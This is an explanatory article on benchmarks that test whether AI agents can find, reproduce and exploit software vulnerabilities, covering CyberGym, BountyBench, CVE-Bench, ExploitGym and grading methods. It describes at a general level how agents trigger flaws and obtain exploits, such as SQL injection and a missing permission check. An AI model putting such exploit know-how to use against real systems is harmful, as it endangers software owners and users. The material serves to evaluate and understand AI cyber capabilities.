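# Naming a software vulnerability without proving it: why AI agents identify the right flaw but fail to produce a working exploit

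## What it takes to name a weakness and what it takes to prove it

Vulnerability research means finding security flaws in software, proving they are real and getting them fixed. For most of its history, people did the proving because the automatic tools that search code flag many flaws that aren't real. Language models have quickly changed this. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology survey of the published evidence, written with university partners, concludes that AI agents can now find and prove flaws in real software without human help. The best agents' findings are valid about as often as an expert's.

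In tests, the same kind of agent sometimes reads a program and correctly identifies the type of flaw it contains, but can't show that the flaw is real by running the program, or can't use it to do anything an attacker would want. How often this happens depends on the model, the type of flaw and, more than one might expect, what the testers accept as success.

### One flaw in plain words

Lunary is a platform for developers of AI applications, who keep their work there in projects. In one version, users could delete somebody else's project because the code never checked whether they had permission. *BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, uses this flaw as its running example. The benchmark contains 40 flaws for which outside researchers earned bug bounties, the rewards that software projects pay for valid reports.

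The general mistake here is a missing permission check, which many programs share. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that "could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a public, numbered list of flaw types, and a weakness class is usually an entry on that list. Another well-known class is SQL injection, in which a program puts a user's input into a database command without checking it properly, and the database then carries out any commands in that input.

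A vulnerability is a particular case of a weakness that could cause harm, such as the missing check at this place in this version of Lunary. Once the case becomes public, it can receive a CVE identifier, which OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains belongs to one specific vulnerability in one specific product. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require the organisations that assign identifiers to have "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists, but let them judge what counts as reasonable. The rules don't require a working attack, but they do require the record to state the type or cause of the flaw, preferably as a CWE entry.

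Suppose an agent reports that Lunary's deletion code lacks a permission check. This is a named finding because it gives the flaw's class, and in this case its location, without evidence from running the code. If the agent then sets up two test accounts and shows that one can delete the other's project, it has a confirmed finding. The script that deletes the project is a proof of concept, which is any input or script that makes a flaw take effect, even if it only crashes the program. A working exploit is a proof of concept that also achieves a forbidden result, such as reading protected data or running the attacker's code.

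An agent here is a language model together with the software that lets it run commands. In BountyBench, the model issues a command inside an isolated computer environment, reads the output to choose its next command, and repeats this until it submits an answer. The full record of commands, outputs and reasoning is called the trajectory.

### Two gaps under one phrase

"The agent failed to exploit the flaw" can describe two quite different failures.

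One gap lies between naming a flaw and triggering it. Someone can know that a program mishandles memory in its image reader without knowing which image file will pass all the earlier checks and reach the faulty line in the right state. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) isolates this step fairly well by naming the flaw for the agent. It provides the source code and a description of a known flaw, including its type, root cause and approximate location, and asks for an input that triggers it. Models from 2025 did poorly. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 17.9% of the 1,507 flaws, and GPT-5 with extended reasoning succeeded on 22.0%.

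Those numbers are out of date. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *POMA* that recent public agent systems score above 90% on CyberGym, but that much of such a score comes from the software around the model. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 68.7% in one agent framework and 84.0% in another. This is an elicitation gap, the difference between what a model can do and what a particular set-up draws out of it. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models, including GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5, in the same minimal set-up, the old difficulty returned. Correct facts about a flaw degraded as the models turned them into exact positions, values and code. On ten tasks with real software, no attempt met every condition for reproducing the right flaw.

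The other failure comes later, when an agent can trigger a flaw but can't use it to achieve a forbidden result. Triggering a flaw may only crash the program, and an attacker usually wants control. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests this next step, which CyberGym leaves out. It gives the agent an input that already triggers the flaw, and the agent must extend that input until it runs code without authorisation. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120, with a two-hour limit per flaw and the standard defences switched off.

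In most attempts, newer models still trigger the flaw but fail to complete an exploit. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 flawed programs in compiled form, without source code, along with the repaired versions. GPT-5.6 triggered the flaw in 88 tasks and completed an exploit in 20. For Claude Opus 5 the counts were 85 and 6, and for Kimi K3 they were 64 and 0.

Some crashes may not be exploitable, so the agents may not be responsible for the whole difference. Wijayadi and colleagues therefore looked at the 22 tasks that at least one agent had exploited. An exploit was possible on each of these, so the shortfall there is due to the agents. GPT-5.6 stopped at a crash on two of them, Opus 5 on 13 and Kimi K3 on 17.

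The amount of work between triggering a flaw and achieving the forbidden result depends on the flaw. For Lunary there is hardly any, because deleting another person's project does both. For a memory error in a compiled program, this step can be most of the work. Two benchmarks may therefore both report an "exploit rate" but require very different amounts of work after the flaw is triggered.

Test designers can separate failures to find a flaw from failures to exploit it by choosing what information to give the agent. *AgentXploit* (2026), a benchmark of 72 vulnerabilities in AI agent software, has a mode that supplies the description of the flaw and the goal of the attack, so failures in that mode can't come from not finding the flaw. CyberGym has four levels of help, ranging from the code alone to the code plus the description, the location of the crash and the fix.

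### How testers decide that an attempt succeeded

The easiest method compares the agent's answer with a label for whether the program is vulnerable, which class of flaw it has, or which function contains the flaw. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how this method can accept a wrong answer, using a real function from a program that fetches newsgroup messages. The function can fail because it uses memory that it never obtained. Developers repaired that flaw, but the same function contains a second one of the same class, involving a different variable. An agent that reports only the second flaw gets the verdict, the function and the class right but misses the flaw under test.

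A stricter approach is to check the explanation itself. Reading thousands of reports takes a lot of time, so the reader is often another language model. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), the judge receives the CVE description, the developers' note on the fix and the fix itself, and marks each finding as matching or not. The judge comes from a different model family to avoid bias, and people recheck every match. *Beyond True or False* (2026) uses a similar judge to check whether a correct verdict also identifies the right root cause.

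Judging can also be too strict. Sun and colleagues observe that one analyst may trace a flaw forwards from its source and another backwards from its effect, so a judge that accepts only one path will reject one of them. Even a good judge grades only text. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, refuse to use model judges because, they argue, such judges add bias and can't be trusted to tell a claimed ability from a demonstrated one.

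The remaining steps require running the program. An oracle is the automatic check for whether an attempt worked. For memory errors, the usual oracle is a sanitizer, a compiler option that inserts checks around risky memory operations. When one of these checks catches a violation, the program halts with a detailed report. Sanitizers are useful, but they don't catch every kind of flaw, and Lunary's missing permission check would never trigger one. Lee and Brumley found that flaws in the part of Google's V8 JavaScript engine that compiles code on the fly rarely cause crashes, because the fault is incorrect compiler output.

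A crash also doesn't show which flaw caused it. In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues found that agents targeting one known flaw sometimes triggered another. Some of these inputs still crashed the program after the known flaw was patched, revealing 10 previously unknown vulnerabilities and 17 inadequate patches. These were useful research findings, but a test that accepted any crash would have credited agents with reproducing the target flaw even when they had triggered a different one.

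The remedy is to run the same input on the program before and after the repair. CyberGym counts an attempt as a success only if the sanitizer reports a violation before the repair and none after it. BountyBench applies the same idea to flaws that don't cause crashes. For Lunary, it checks that the project disappears in the version without the permission check and survives in the version with it. This method requires a correct repair, which nobody has written yet for a newly found flaw.

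The strictest oracle checks for the forbidden effect itself. Typically, testers put a secret string, called the flag, where the agent can't legitimately read it, and the agent must submit it. Tests on web applications check for a wider range of effects. *CVE-Bench* (2025) covers 40 severe known vulnerabilities in web applications. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), the outcomes it checks include reading files, changing a database and logging in as administrator without permission. Which effects count as success is partly the benchmark designers' choice. A later version of CVE-Bench stopped accepting arbitrary file uploads and required remote code execution instead.

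A captured flag proves that an exploit did harm, but not that it used the intended flaw. ExploitGym therefore adds a model judge that reads the whole trajectory, and CyberBinGym has people audit its successes. BountyBench more simply requires the exploit to succeed on the flawed version and fail on the repaired one. Even these checks can err, and *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) treats crashes and success messages only as candidate signals.

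### A worked example with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is invented. A collection of programs contains 100 real flaws. An agent correctly names 80 of them, confirms 40 by running the program and turns 20 into working exploits. It also reports 60 flaws that don't exist. The oracle in this example makes no mistakes, so requiring proof eliminates all 60 false reports.

| What counts as a finding | Real flaws credited | Detection rate | False reports left | Share of reports that are true |
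|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 80 of 100 | 80% | 60 | 80 of 140 (57%) |
| Confirmation by a run | 40 of 100 | 40% | 0 | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Working exploit | 20 of 100 | 20% | 0 | 20 of 20 (100%) |

The same agent on the same day detects 80%, 40% or 20% of the flaws.

A conversion rate is the share of attempts reaching one stage that also reach the next. If an agent names 80 of 100 flaws, confirms 40 and exploits 20, its conversion rate is 50% from naming to confirming and 50% from confirming to exploiting. Its final score is the product of the rates at all three stages, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%. Another agent that names only 25 flaws, confirms 20 and exploits all 20 gets the same score, but its main weakness is spotting flaws. Better exploit-writing would not raise its score, because it already exploits every flaw it confirms.

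A conversion rate only makes sense when the later successes are a subset of the earlier ones. In CyberBinGym, Wijayadi and colleagues score triggered flaws and exploits independently, and an agent may win the flag through a different flaw from the one that the repair removed. GPT-5.6's 20 exploits and 88 triggered flaws therefore don't give a conversion rate of 23%.

In the table, requiring confirmation cuts the agent's reports from 140 to 40. This removes all 60 false reports, as intended, but also 40 true ones. So 40% of the 100 discarded reports described real flaws, and anyone who reads "unproved" as "false" will leave those flaws unfixed.

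The table also shows why agents can look excellent in a survey and mediocre in a benchmark. Lbath and colleagues grade systems by the share of reported results that are correct, because nobody knows how many flaws a system missed in real software. The invented agent scores 100% on that measure if it reports only what it has confirmed, even though it leaves 60 flaws unreported. Its score before proof is 57%, which would be weak by current standards, since independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Claude Mythos Preview findings they assessed.

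### Who needs which standard

Defenders have reason to care about all three. A correct report without a proof still identifies a flaw to fix. A working exploit shows how severe the flaw is and, as the ExploitGym paper argues, helps defenders decide what to patch first.

Maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software and receive its vulnerability reports, lose time to false ones. According to Lbath and colleagues, about 5% of the reports that the data-transfer tool curl received in 2025 were confirmed, compared with 97% at the encryption library wolfSSL. At 5%, a maintainer reads about twenty reports to find one real flaw, so requiring proof starts to look worthwhile even if it excludes some true reports.

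The exploit matters most to those who judge how dangerous a model is. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the High level in cybersecurity by developing working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or by giving meaningful help with complex intrusions. One route to the Critical level is to find such flaws and develop functional exploits for them in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*. A model that only names flaws, however accurately, doesn't meet the exploit criterion at either level.

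However, a failed exploit is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. On 20 of the CyberBinGym tasks, GPT-5.6's exploit rate rose from 11.7% with one attempt to 25% with three.

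## Studies that grade the written answer without running anything

A correct written answer can be weak evidence too. Comparing a model's verdict with a label takes so little work that researchers can test thousands of cases, but guessing gets half of a balanced set right. Several research groups therefore grade the explanation as well.

### Right verdict, wrong explanation

*Beyond True or False*, from February 2026, measures how often a correct verdict comes with a wrong explanation. The researchers paired the vulnerable code for each of 114 known flaws with its repaired version, for a total of 228 samples. Ten models, from GPT-3.5 to Grok-4, had to give a verdict and a root cause for each sample, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that named the weakness class to look for. GPT-5 then compared each root cause with an expert-checked reference.

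In one example, a function that copies a network address can read past the end of the memory holding it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled the function vulnerable, but it attributed the flaw to a different line, which formats text, and described the faulty copying as "good practice". A developer who trusted this report would change the wrong line and leave the flaw in place.

Ten models each assessed 228 samples under two prompts, producing 4,560 outputs. GPT-5 rejected the explanation in 2,846 of them (62%), including outputs whose verdict was also wrong. Of the 2,394 outputs with a correct verdict, 725 (30.3%) had a wrong explanation. Naming the weakness class in the prompt lowered this share from 34.6% to 26.1%.

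The same counts imply that only 52.5% of the ten models' combined verdicts were correct. Half the samples were vulnerable, so random guessing would have scored about 50%, with no sound reasoning behind the correct verdicts.

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. In a small exploratory test, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which could look up more of the project's code themselves, had F1 scores of 78% and 81% on reasoning. F1 combines the share of flaws explained correctly with the share of reports that are right. The 30% figure is therefore probably too high for current agents, though nobody has run the full study on them.

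Some of the correct explanations were also fragile. In 100 small test programs, the researchers renamed variables and inserted code that never runs, without changing the flaw. With the plain prompt, the average reasoning score fell by 26.7 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score dropped from 69% to 23%, which is hard to explain if the model was following what the code does.

Two researchers read 400 of the explanations, half of which GPT-5 had accepted and half rejected, and sorted the failures into twelve types.

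| Where the analysis fails | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| Focus | Examining code unrelated to the flaw |
| Reading the code | Misreading how data moves; misreading which paths can run; misreading the logic inside one function; misreading how functions interact |
| Reasoning | Ignoring evidence against the conclusion; taking a surface feature for the cause; starting from a false assumption; contradicting an earlier step |
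| Text generation | Inventing code that doesn't exist; building an implausible attack from weak clues; repeating generic remarks |

When GPT-5 sorted all 2,846 rejected explanations into these types, misread code and faulty reasoning were the most common for every model. Invented code was less common. An agent that misreads which paths can run will struggle to find an input that reaches the faulty line, even if it has named the flaw correctly.

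### The Lucky Hit Rate

In *DREA*, Sun and Meng (2026) call a correct "vulnerable" verdict with wrong reasoning a Lucky Hit. The Lucky Hit Rate is the share of correct "vulnerable" verdicts that are Lucky Hits. It isn't directly comparable with the 30.3% above, because that figure also covers code that models correctly called safe.

Sun and Meng's test set contains 100 flaws in Python projects, each with its repair. In one, which resembles the Lunary flaw, a function for publishing drafts checks for a general permission but not for permission to publish the particular draft. The general check lets anyone through, but you can only see this by reading code in other files. DREA is a pair of agents built for such cases. One forms a theory about the flaw, and the other, a cheaper model, searches the project for the code needed to test it. Sun and Meng compared DREA with showing the same model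 only the function.

| Model and set-up | Flaws correctly called vulnerable (of 100) | With sound reasoning | Lucky Hit Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, function only | 39 | 23 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, DREA | 80 | 36 | 55% |
| GLM-4.7, function only | 54 | 29 | 46% |
| GLM-4.7, DREA | 59 | 32 | 46% |
| GPT-5.2, function only | 42 | 31 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2, DREA | 53 | 36 | 32% |

Access to the project doubled DeepSeek-V3.2's correct verdicts, but 28 of the 41 extra ones were Lucky Hits. Sun and Meng think this is because the extra flaws were harder to explain. When the reasoning failed, the models often gave "insufficient input validation" as the cause, whatever the flaw was.

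If a model describes a plausible flaw other than the documented one, its reasoning is graded as wrong. In some Lucky Hits, the model may therefore have found a real flaw that nobody had recorded, but confirming this would require further investigation.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026), two security experts read explanations from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4. The test used 64 cases of use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released, along with the repaired versions. Each model got 46% to 60% of its verdicts right but identified the right class for only 3% to 16% of the flaws. About 60% of the correct verdicts came with claims that were false or could not be checked against the code.

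This is partly due to the set-up. The models saw isolated functions and had to assume what the surrounding code did. Sonnet 5, for example, called one Linux function safe because other code always passes it valid data, but the prompt didn't include that code.

### How the score falls as the answer must be more exact

A benchmark can score whether an agent identifies the function that contains the flaw, the exact statement, the weakness class, or all three. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for each on 100 Linux kernel flaws. The study tested 37 public "skills", which are packages of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Claude Code ran each skill with four different models, for 14,800 runs. The agent could read the whole kernel source and was given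 the names of the files that the eventual repair changed, so it knew roughly where to look.

Even so, 71% of runs got none of the three elements right. The agent got the function right in 24.4% of runs, both the function and the statement in 18.3%, and all three elements in 11.1%. Three quarters of the runs that found the function also found the statement, and about 60% of those also named the right class.

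The agent named the right vulnerability class in 15.7% of all runs, but only 11.1% of runs were fully correct. In nearly three out of ten runs where it named the right class, it did not identify the right location. A test that graded only the class would have counted those runs as successes.

Conversely, 39.4% of the runs that found the exact statement gave the wrong class. Some of these may be near misses rather than misunderstandings of the code, because the ten classes in the test overlap. For example, use-after-free is a kind of "expired pointer dereference", and both are on the list.

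Fully correct rates ranged from 3% to 15.75% across the 37 skills. Across the four models, they ranged from 5.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 20.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Memorisation might explain some of DeepSeek's lead. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that high scores on public benchmarks may reflect memorisation, and DeepSeek's August 2026 version was the only one of the four released after all the flaws had become public, in June.

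The type of flaw mattered even more. Agents were fully correct in 39.5% of runs on flaws that let a program write past the end of a piece of memory. Xue and colleagues point out that the evidence for such a flaw is often close together, since finding it only requires comparing an index or a length with a size. On locking errors, where parts of a program use the same data without proper coordination, agents found the right function in only 8.7% of runs and the right statement in 1.8%.

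Better instructions help. When the researchers rewrote the five best skills using lessons from failed runs, the fully correct rate on 100 new flaws rose from 6.05% to 11.20%.

### Safe code that looks unsafe

A model that calls all code vulnerable never misses a flaw, so a test also needs safe code that is hard to tell from unsafe code. Amazon Web Services' *The state of AI for security* introduces the company's Deception Benchmark, built for this purpose. It has 9,695 scored samples, roughly half of them safe. A typical safe sample puts a user's input into a database query, which resembles SQL injection, but passes the input safely.

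AWS asked twelve models for a direct verdict in one prompt and a proof of exploit in another. The models answered each prompt in a single turn without running anything, so the proofs were only text.

| Model | Direct prompt: safe code flagged | Direct prompt: flaws missed | Proof prompt: safe code flagged | Proof prompt: flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
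| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

With the direct prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol called about 96% of samples vulnerable, so its verdict carried almost no information. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest false alarm rate of the twelve models and still flagged two in five safe samples. The proof prompt, which asked only for a written proof, reduced false alarms for every model but made every model miss more real flaws. Requiring a working exploit also leads to missed flaws.

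These rates don't apply to ordinary code, because AWS discarded samples that models found easy. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports false alarm rates of 15% to 46% for frontier models on a separate set of 150 samples. Even these rates would cause a lot of wasted work in a large project, where most code is safe.

*SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) is closer to the daily work of security teams, who often run a scanner that searches code for risky patterns and then sort its many alarms by hand. The benchmark mixes 299 real flaws with 2,438 scanner alarms, and an agent that can search the project has to decide which are real. The best agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 58% of the real flaws. Judging from its published scores, it also accepted about 35% of the scanner's false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a similar prompt, caught 72% of the real flaws and accepted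 about 55% of the false alarms.

False alarms outnumber real flaws by eight to one here, so only 17% of the findings the Gemini agent accepted were real, compared with 11% if it had accepted every finding. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. Feiglin and Dar removed the scanner's alarms that were in the same function as a known flaw or of the same class, then assumed the rest were false without checking each one. An agent that spots an unreported flaw therefore loses points. They did inspect a handful of cases where every model disagreed with the label, and found that the models were wrong.

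### Checking the model that grades

Where a model grades the explanations, the results are only as good as that judge.

The 400 explanations that people read for *Beyond True or False* also served as a check on GPT-5's grading. The readers overturned 9% of its rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances, so it was slightly too strict. If the same error rates hold among the correct verdicts, the headline figure of 30.3% falls to about 29%. Sun and Meng had two experts regrade 50 cases. Their judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with one expert on 96% of the cases and with the other on 94%, while the experts agreed with each other on 92%. Fifty cases is a small sample, but occasional grading errors can't account for Lucky Hit Rates of 26% to 55%.

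Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) took fewer precautions in *HoF-Bench*. Their benchmark consists of 95 flaws that an AI system from their company, AISLE, had found in real projects. Ten small, cheap models received the relevant files and tried to find the flaws again. GPT-5.6 Terra then judged whether each report matched the known flaw in its code path, root cause, attack conditions and impact. The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rediscovered 65 of the 95 over four attempts.

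The judge wasn't told which model had written a report, which attempt it came from, or whether the model had received extra background. That guards against bias, but no person audited the judge's decisions. The judge also belongs to the same model family as the winner, and Simecek and colleagues acknowledge that it might give higher scores to reports written in a familiar style. The 65 is therefore less certain than the results that people checked. It also leaves out false alarms, because nobody established whether the unmatched reports were right.

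Human spot checks are limited too, because people can read only a small sample. Hu and colleagues also show how a judge can repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. In their example, a code comment suggests that a function deletes an entry from memory, but the function only removes the entry from an index. A model relied on the comment and correctly reported a use-after-free, but put it in the wrong place. The judge relied on the same comment and accepted the explanation.

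Their remedy is to have the model fill in a form that lists each piece of memory and the points where the program obtains, uses and releases it. Ordinary software can then check most of these entries against the code. The form also lets the researchers test the judge without human graders, by planting a known error, such as a missing step or a reversed verdict, and seeing whether the judge detects it. They report that the system exposes 87% of the reasoning errors that judges of free-form text miss.

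### Whether anyone can reach the flaw

Even a perfect judge could establish only that an explanation agrees with the code or the public record. In most of these tests, the flaw is known to be real because somebody investigated it earlier, and the model's answer adds no evidence that it is. A new flaw has no public record to compare the answer against.

The source code may also not be enough to show whether an attacker can exploit a flaw. In 2,707 of AWS's samples, the code stays the same and only the environment around it changes. For instance, a network rule can block the connection that an attack would need. An agent could name the right class, function and statement for a flaw that an attacker can't reach in the system where the program runs.

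Hu and colleagues treat this as a separate question that requires running the program, and tools such as *OpenAnt* do test their findings this way. A successful run can show that an exploit works, but as AWS points out, no equivalent test can confirm that code is safe.

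## Benchmarks that count a finding only if an exploit runs

A benchmark that runs the agent's exploit can score it without relying on a written explanation. The score still depends on what counts as success and on how much the agent knows about the flaw beforehand. In one 2025 test, the same agent exploited either 5 or 19 of 40 flaws, depending on what the researchers told it.

### Three similar scores from 2025

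Three benchmarks from 2025 first reported best results of 13%, 11.9% and 12.5%. The similarity is a coincidence.

| Benchmark | Flaws | What the agent received | What counted as success | First best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 40 critical flaws in web applications | A running application, with or without the flaw's public description | Any of eight forbidden effects | 13%, with five attempts |
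| CyberGym | 1,507 memory flaws in C and C++ programs | Source code, a runnable program and a description of the flaw | A crash before the repair and none after it | 11.9%, with one attempt |
| BountyBench, Detect task | 40 flaws that earned bounties | Source code, a running system and test accounts | An exploit that works before a repair and fails after it, or that breaks a hidden check on the system | 12.5%, with up to three attempts |

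These benchmarks differ in the models tested, the flaws, the hints given, the number of attempts allowed and the rules for success, so comparing their scores can't show which kind of flaw is harder or how much requiring proof lowers a score.

*CVE-Bench* counts an exploit as successful if it produces any of eight effects: making the site unavailable, reading files, creating a file, reading the database, changing the database, logging in as administrator, raising a user's privileges or making the server contact a forbidden address. A grading program runs beside the application and checks for all eight, regardless of which flaw produces them. In one task, an agent called AutoGPT received the description of an SQL injection flaw in a payroll system but got in through an easier one in the login form.

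Vulnerability descriptions usually raise an agent's score, but they can also direct it to a harder target. AutoGPT did better over five attempts without descriptions than with them because, according to its logs, it sometimes found easier flaws than the documented ones when left to choose.

The CVE-Bench paper attributes the 13% to different settings in different passages. *CyberEvolver*, which later collected published results, lists best rates of 10% without a description and 12.5% with one.

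The choice of tool also affected these results. One of the better set-ups was a team of agents with access to sqlmap, a standard program that automates SQL injection. In one run, sqlmap confirmed a flaw. The coordinating agent then told the others to write their own attack, and all 12 attempts failed. The team went back to sqlmap and used it to extract the data.

All of these runs used GPT-4o. In February 2026, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, with neither a description nor source code. The CyberEvolver paper warns that its list isn't a controlled leaderboard. OpenAI's run covered only 34 of the 40 tasks, and auditors have found faults in some of the benchmark's checks. The six missing tasks can't explain the rise, because GPT-5.3-Codex would still have scored about 77% if it had failed them all.

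### What a hint is worth

Better evidence on hints comes from tests that keep the model and the flaws the same and change only the information.

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on CyberGym in OpenHands, an open-source agent framework. It triggered 3.5% of the flaws when given only the code, and 9.4% when also given a description of the flaw. The median description is 24 words long. Adding the location of the crash, and then the repair itself, raised the rate well above 9.4%.

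The 3.5% probably understates what the agent found, because an agent given no description of the target flaw may trigger a different one and get no credit.

Wang and colleagues also ran agents with no target flaw on the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which people traced to 22 distinct, previously unknown flaws. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which led to 7 such flaws. These results have no success rate because nobody knows how many flaws the projects contain.

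The best systems now exceed 90% when given a description. The difference between 3.5% and 9.4% still shows how much the description helped one 2025 model, though a stronger model might need it less.

The gap in BountyBench was larger. Zhang and colleagues gave the same agents separate Detect, Exploit and Patch tasks. In the Detect task, an agent must find a flaw nobody has told it about, while in the Exploit task it receives the details of the flaw and the exact effect its exploit must achieve. Codex CLI, running the o3 model, solved 12.5% of the Detect tasks and 47.5% of the Exploit tasks.

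The Detect and Exploit tasks both require a working exploit, so the difference between their success rates doesn't measure how much harder it is to prove a flaw than to notice one. The information given to the agent can explain the difference. For the Lunary flaw, an agent in the Detect task had to discover the missing permission check by itself. In the Exploit task, it received a description of the flaw, the identifier of the project to delete and an account to use.

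An agent in the Detect task can exploit any recorded flaw in that version of the software, while the Exploit task requires one particular effect. The agent did far worse on Detect, even though this difference should make it easier. However, an agent that exploits a real but unrecorded flaw in Detect gets credit only if it also causes a hidden check to fail, such as a check that the server still responds.

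Zhang and colleagues tried intermediate hints as well, one of which was just the weakness class. Performance rose with the amount of information.

The Patch task shows that an agent can understand a flaw well enough to remove it without being able to exploit it. Codex CLI with o3 repaired 36 of 40 flaws (90%) when given details of each one. It exploited 19 of the 40. So for at least 17 flaws, it wrote a repair that stopped the researchers' exploit and kept the software working, but produced no successful exploit of its own.

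This pattern depended on the software around the model. In Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 87.5% of the flaws and exploited 57.5%. In the researchers' own simpler agent, the same model with extended reasoning exploited 67.5% and repaired no more than 60%. Coding agents have code-editing tools, which may help more with repairs than with attacks. These systems date from the first half of 2025, so the rates are weak evidence of how current models perform.

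### Exploit code that runs but triggers nothing

An agent can also have the exact location of a flaw and still write an exploit that runs without errors but has no effect. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, tested for this on 80 known flaws in web software. They gave each agent the file and line of the flaw and asked for a script that exploits it. They recorded separately whether the script ran and whether it triggered the flaw, and checked the results by hand.

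Three agent frameworks, each run with three models, produced nine sets of results, four of which show the range. The last column is the second rate divided by the first.

| Agent and model | Script ran | Flaw triggered | Share of running scripts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.0% | 21.3% | 30% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4.1 | 66.3% | 13.8% | 21% |
| CAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.8% | 17.5% | 52% |
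| CAI, GPT-4.1 | 25.0% | 20.0% | 80% |

CAI with GPT-4.1 ranked second of the nine by flaws triggered, but a benchmark that accepted any script that ran would rank it last. Checking only that a script runs without errors can therefore misrank agents, which makes it a poor substitute for a real oracle.

Liu and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the environment needed to trigger a flaw. A web application may need a database in the right state, several connected services and a logged-in user. Agents using OpenHands and Claude Sonnet 4 triggered half of the prototype pollution flaws but none of the SQL injection flaws. Prototype pollution flaws affect JavaScript libraries, and triggering them usually requires little more than an installed package.

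A follow-up test on 12 SQL injection flaws shows how much of that failure came from trouble logging in. In the easiest version, the researchers gave the agent a login token, which tells the application that a user has already signed in. In the next, they told the agent to log in by itself. In the hardest, they gave it no help with logging in.

| Help with logging in | OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | Average of all nine pairs |
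|---|---|---|
| Login token supplied | 67% | 50% |
| Agent told to log in itself | 50% | 28% |
| No help | 8% | 3% |

The flaws, agents and models stayed the same throughout. The agents evidently could write many of the exploits, since they succeeded once they had a token. A benchmark that didn't provide a token would show them as almost unable to exploit SQL injection. With only 12 flaws, each accounts for about eight percentage points, but a fall from 50% to 3% across nine pairs is too consistent to be chance.

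Liu and colleagues banned browsers, so agents had to handle logins from the command line, which caused part of the difficulty. An agent with a browser might have had much less trouble.

Liu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on ten flaws, with and without extended reasoning. In OpenHands, extended reasoning raised the rate of finding the right file from 40% to 70%, but it didn't improve the rate of triggering the flaw in any of the three frameworks. Although the sample is small and the model is more than a year old, the result suggests that better analysis doesn't necessarily produce a better exploit when the obstacle is in the running system.

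### Starting from the code alone

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) withholds the description of the flaw that CyberGym's main task supplies. It contains 920 known flaws from 139 C and C++ projects with a median size of about 613,000 lines of code. The agent gets the code and the tools to build it, but no crash report or example input. It has to find a flaw, write an input that crashes the program and repair the code.

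The automatic checks follow the same order. The input must crash the program, the repair must stop that crash, and the project's own tests must still pass. A further check tests whether the repair also stops the crash from the documented flaw, which the benchmark was built around. If it does, the agent probably found that flaw. For comparison, the researchers also ran a repair-only version that gives the agent the crashing input and the crash report.

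| Model | Repair only | Agent's input crashes the program | Repair works and tests pass | Repair also stops the documented crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Once GPT-5.4 had crashed a program, it produced a valid repair 97% of the time. Nearly all of its failures came before the first crash. The checks don't show why it failed there, because an agent that spotted the flaw but couldn't find an input that reached it gets the same zero as an agent that noticed nothing.

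The last two columns score the same runs and differ only in the rule for success, yet GPT-5.4's rate falls from 65.9% to 22.2%. Shi and colleagues treat the higher rate as the measure of success, because an agent that finds a different flaw has still found a flaw. That seems right for testing whether agents can find and fix problems, but the lower rate is a closer measure of whether they can find a particular flaw. The lower rate may still be slightly too low, because some repairs only add a guard at the point of the crash. Such a repair can fail to stop a second input that reaches the flaw another way, even when the agent found the documented flaw.

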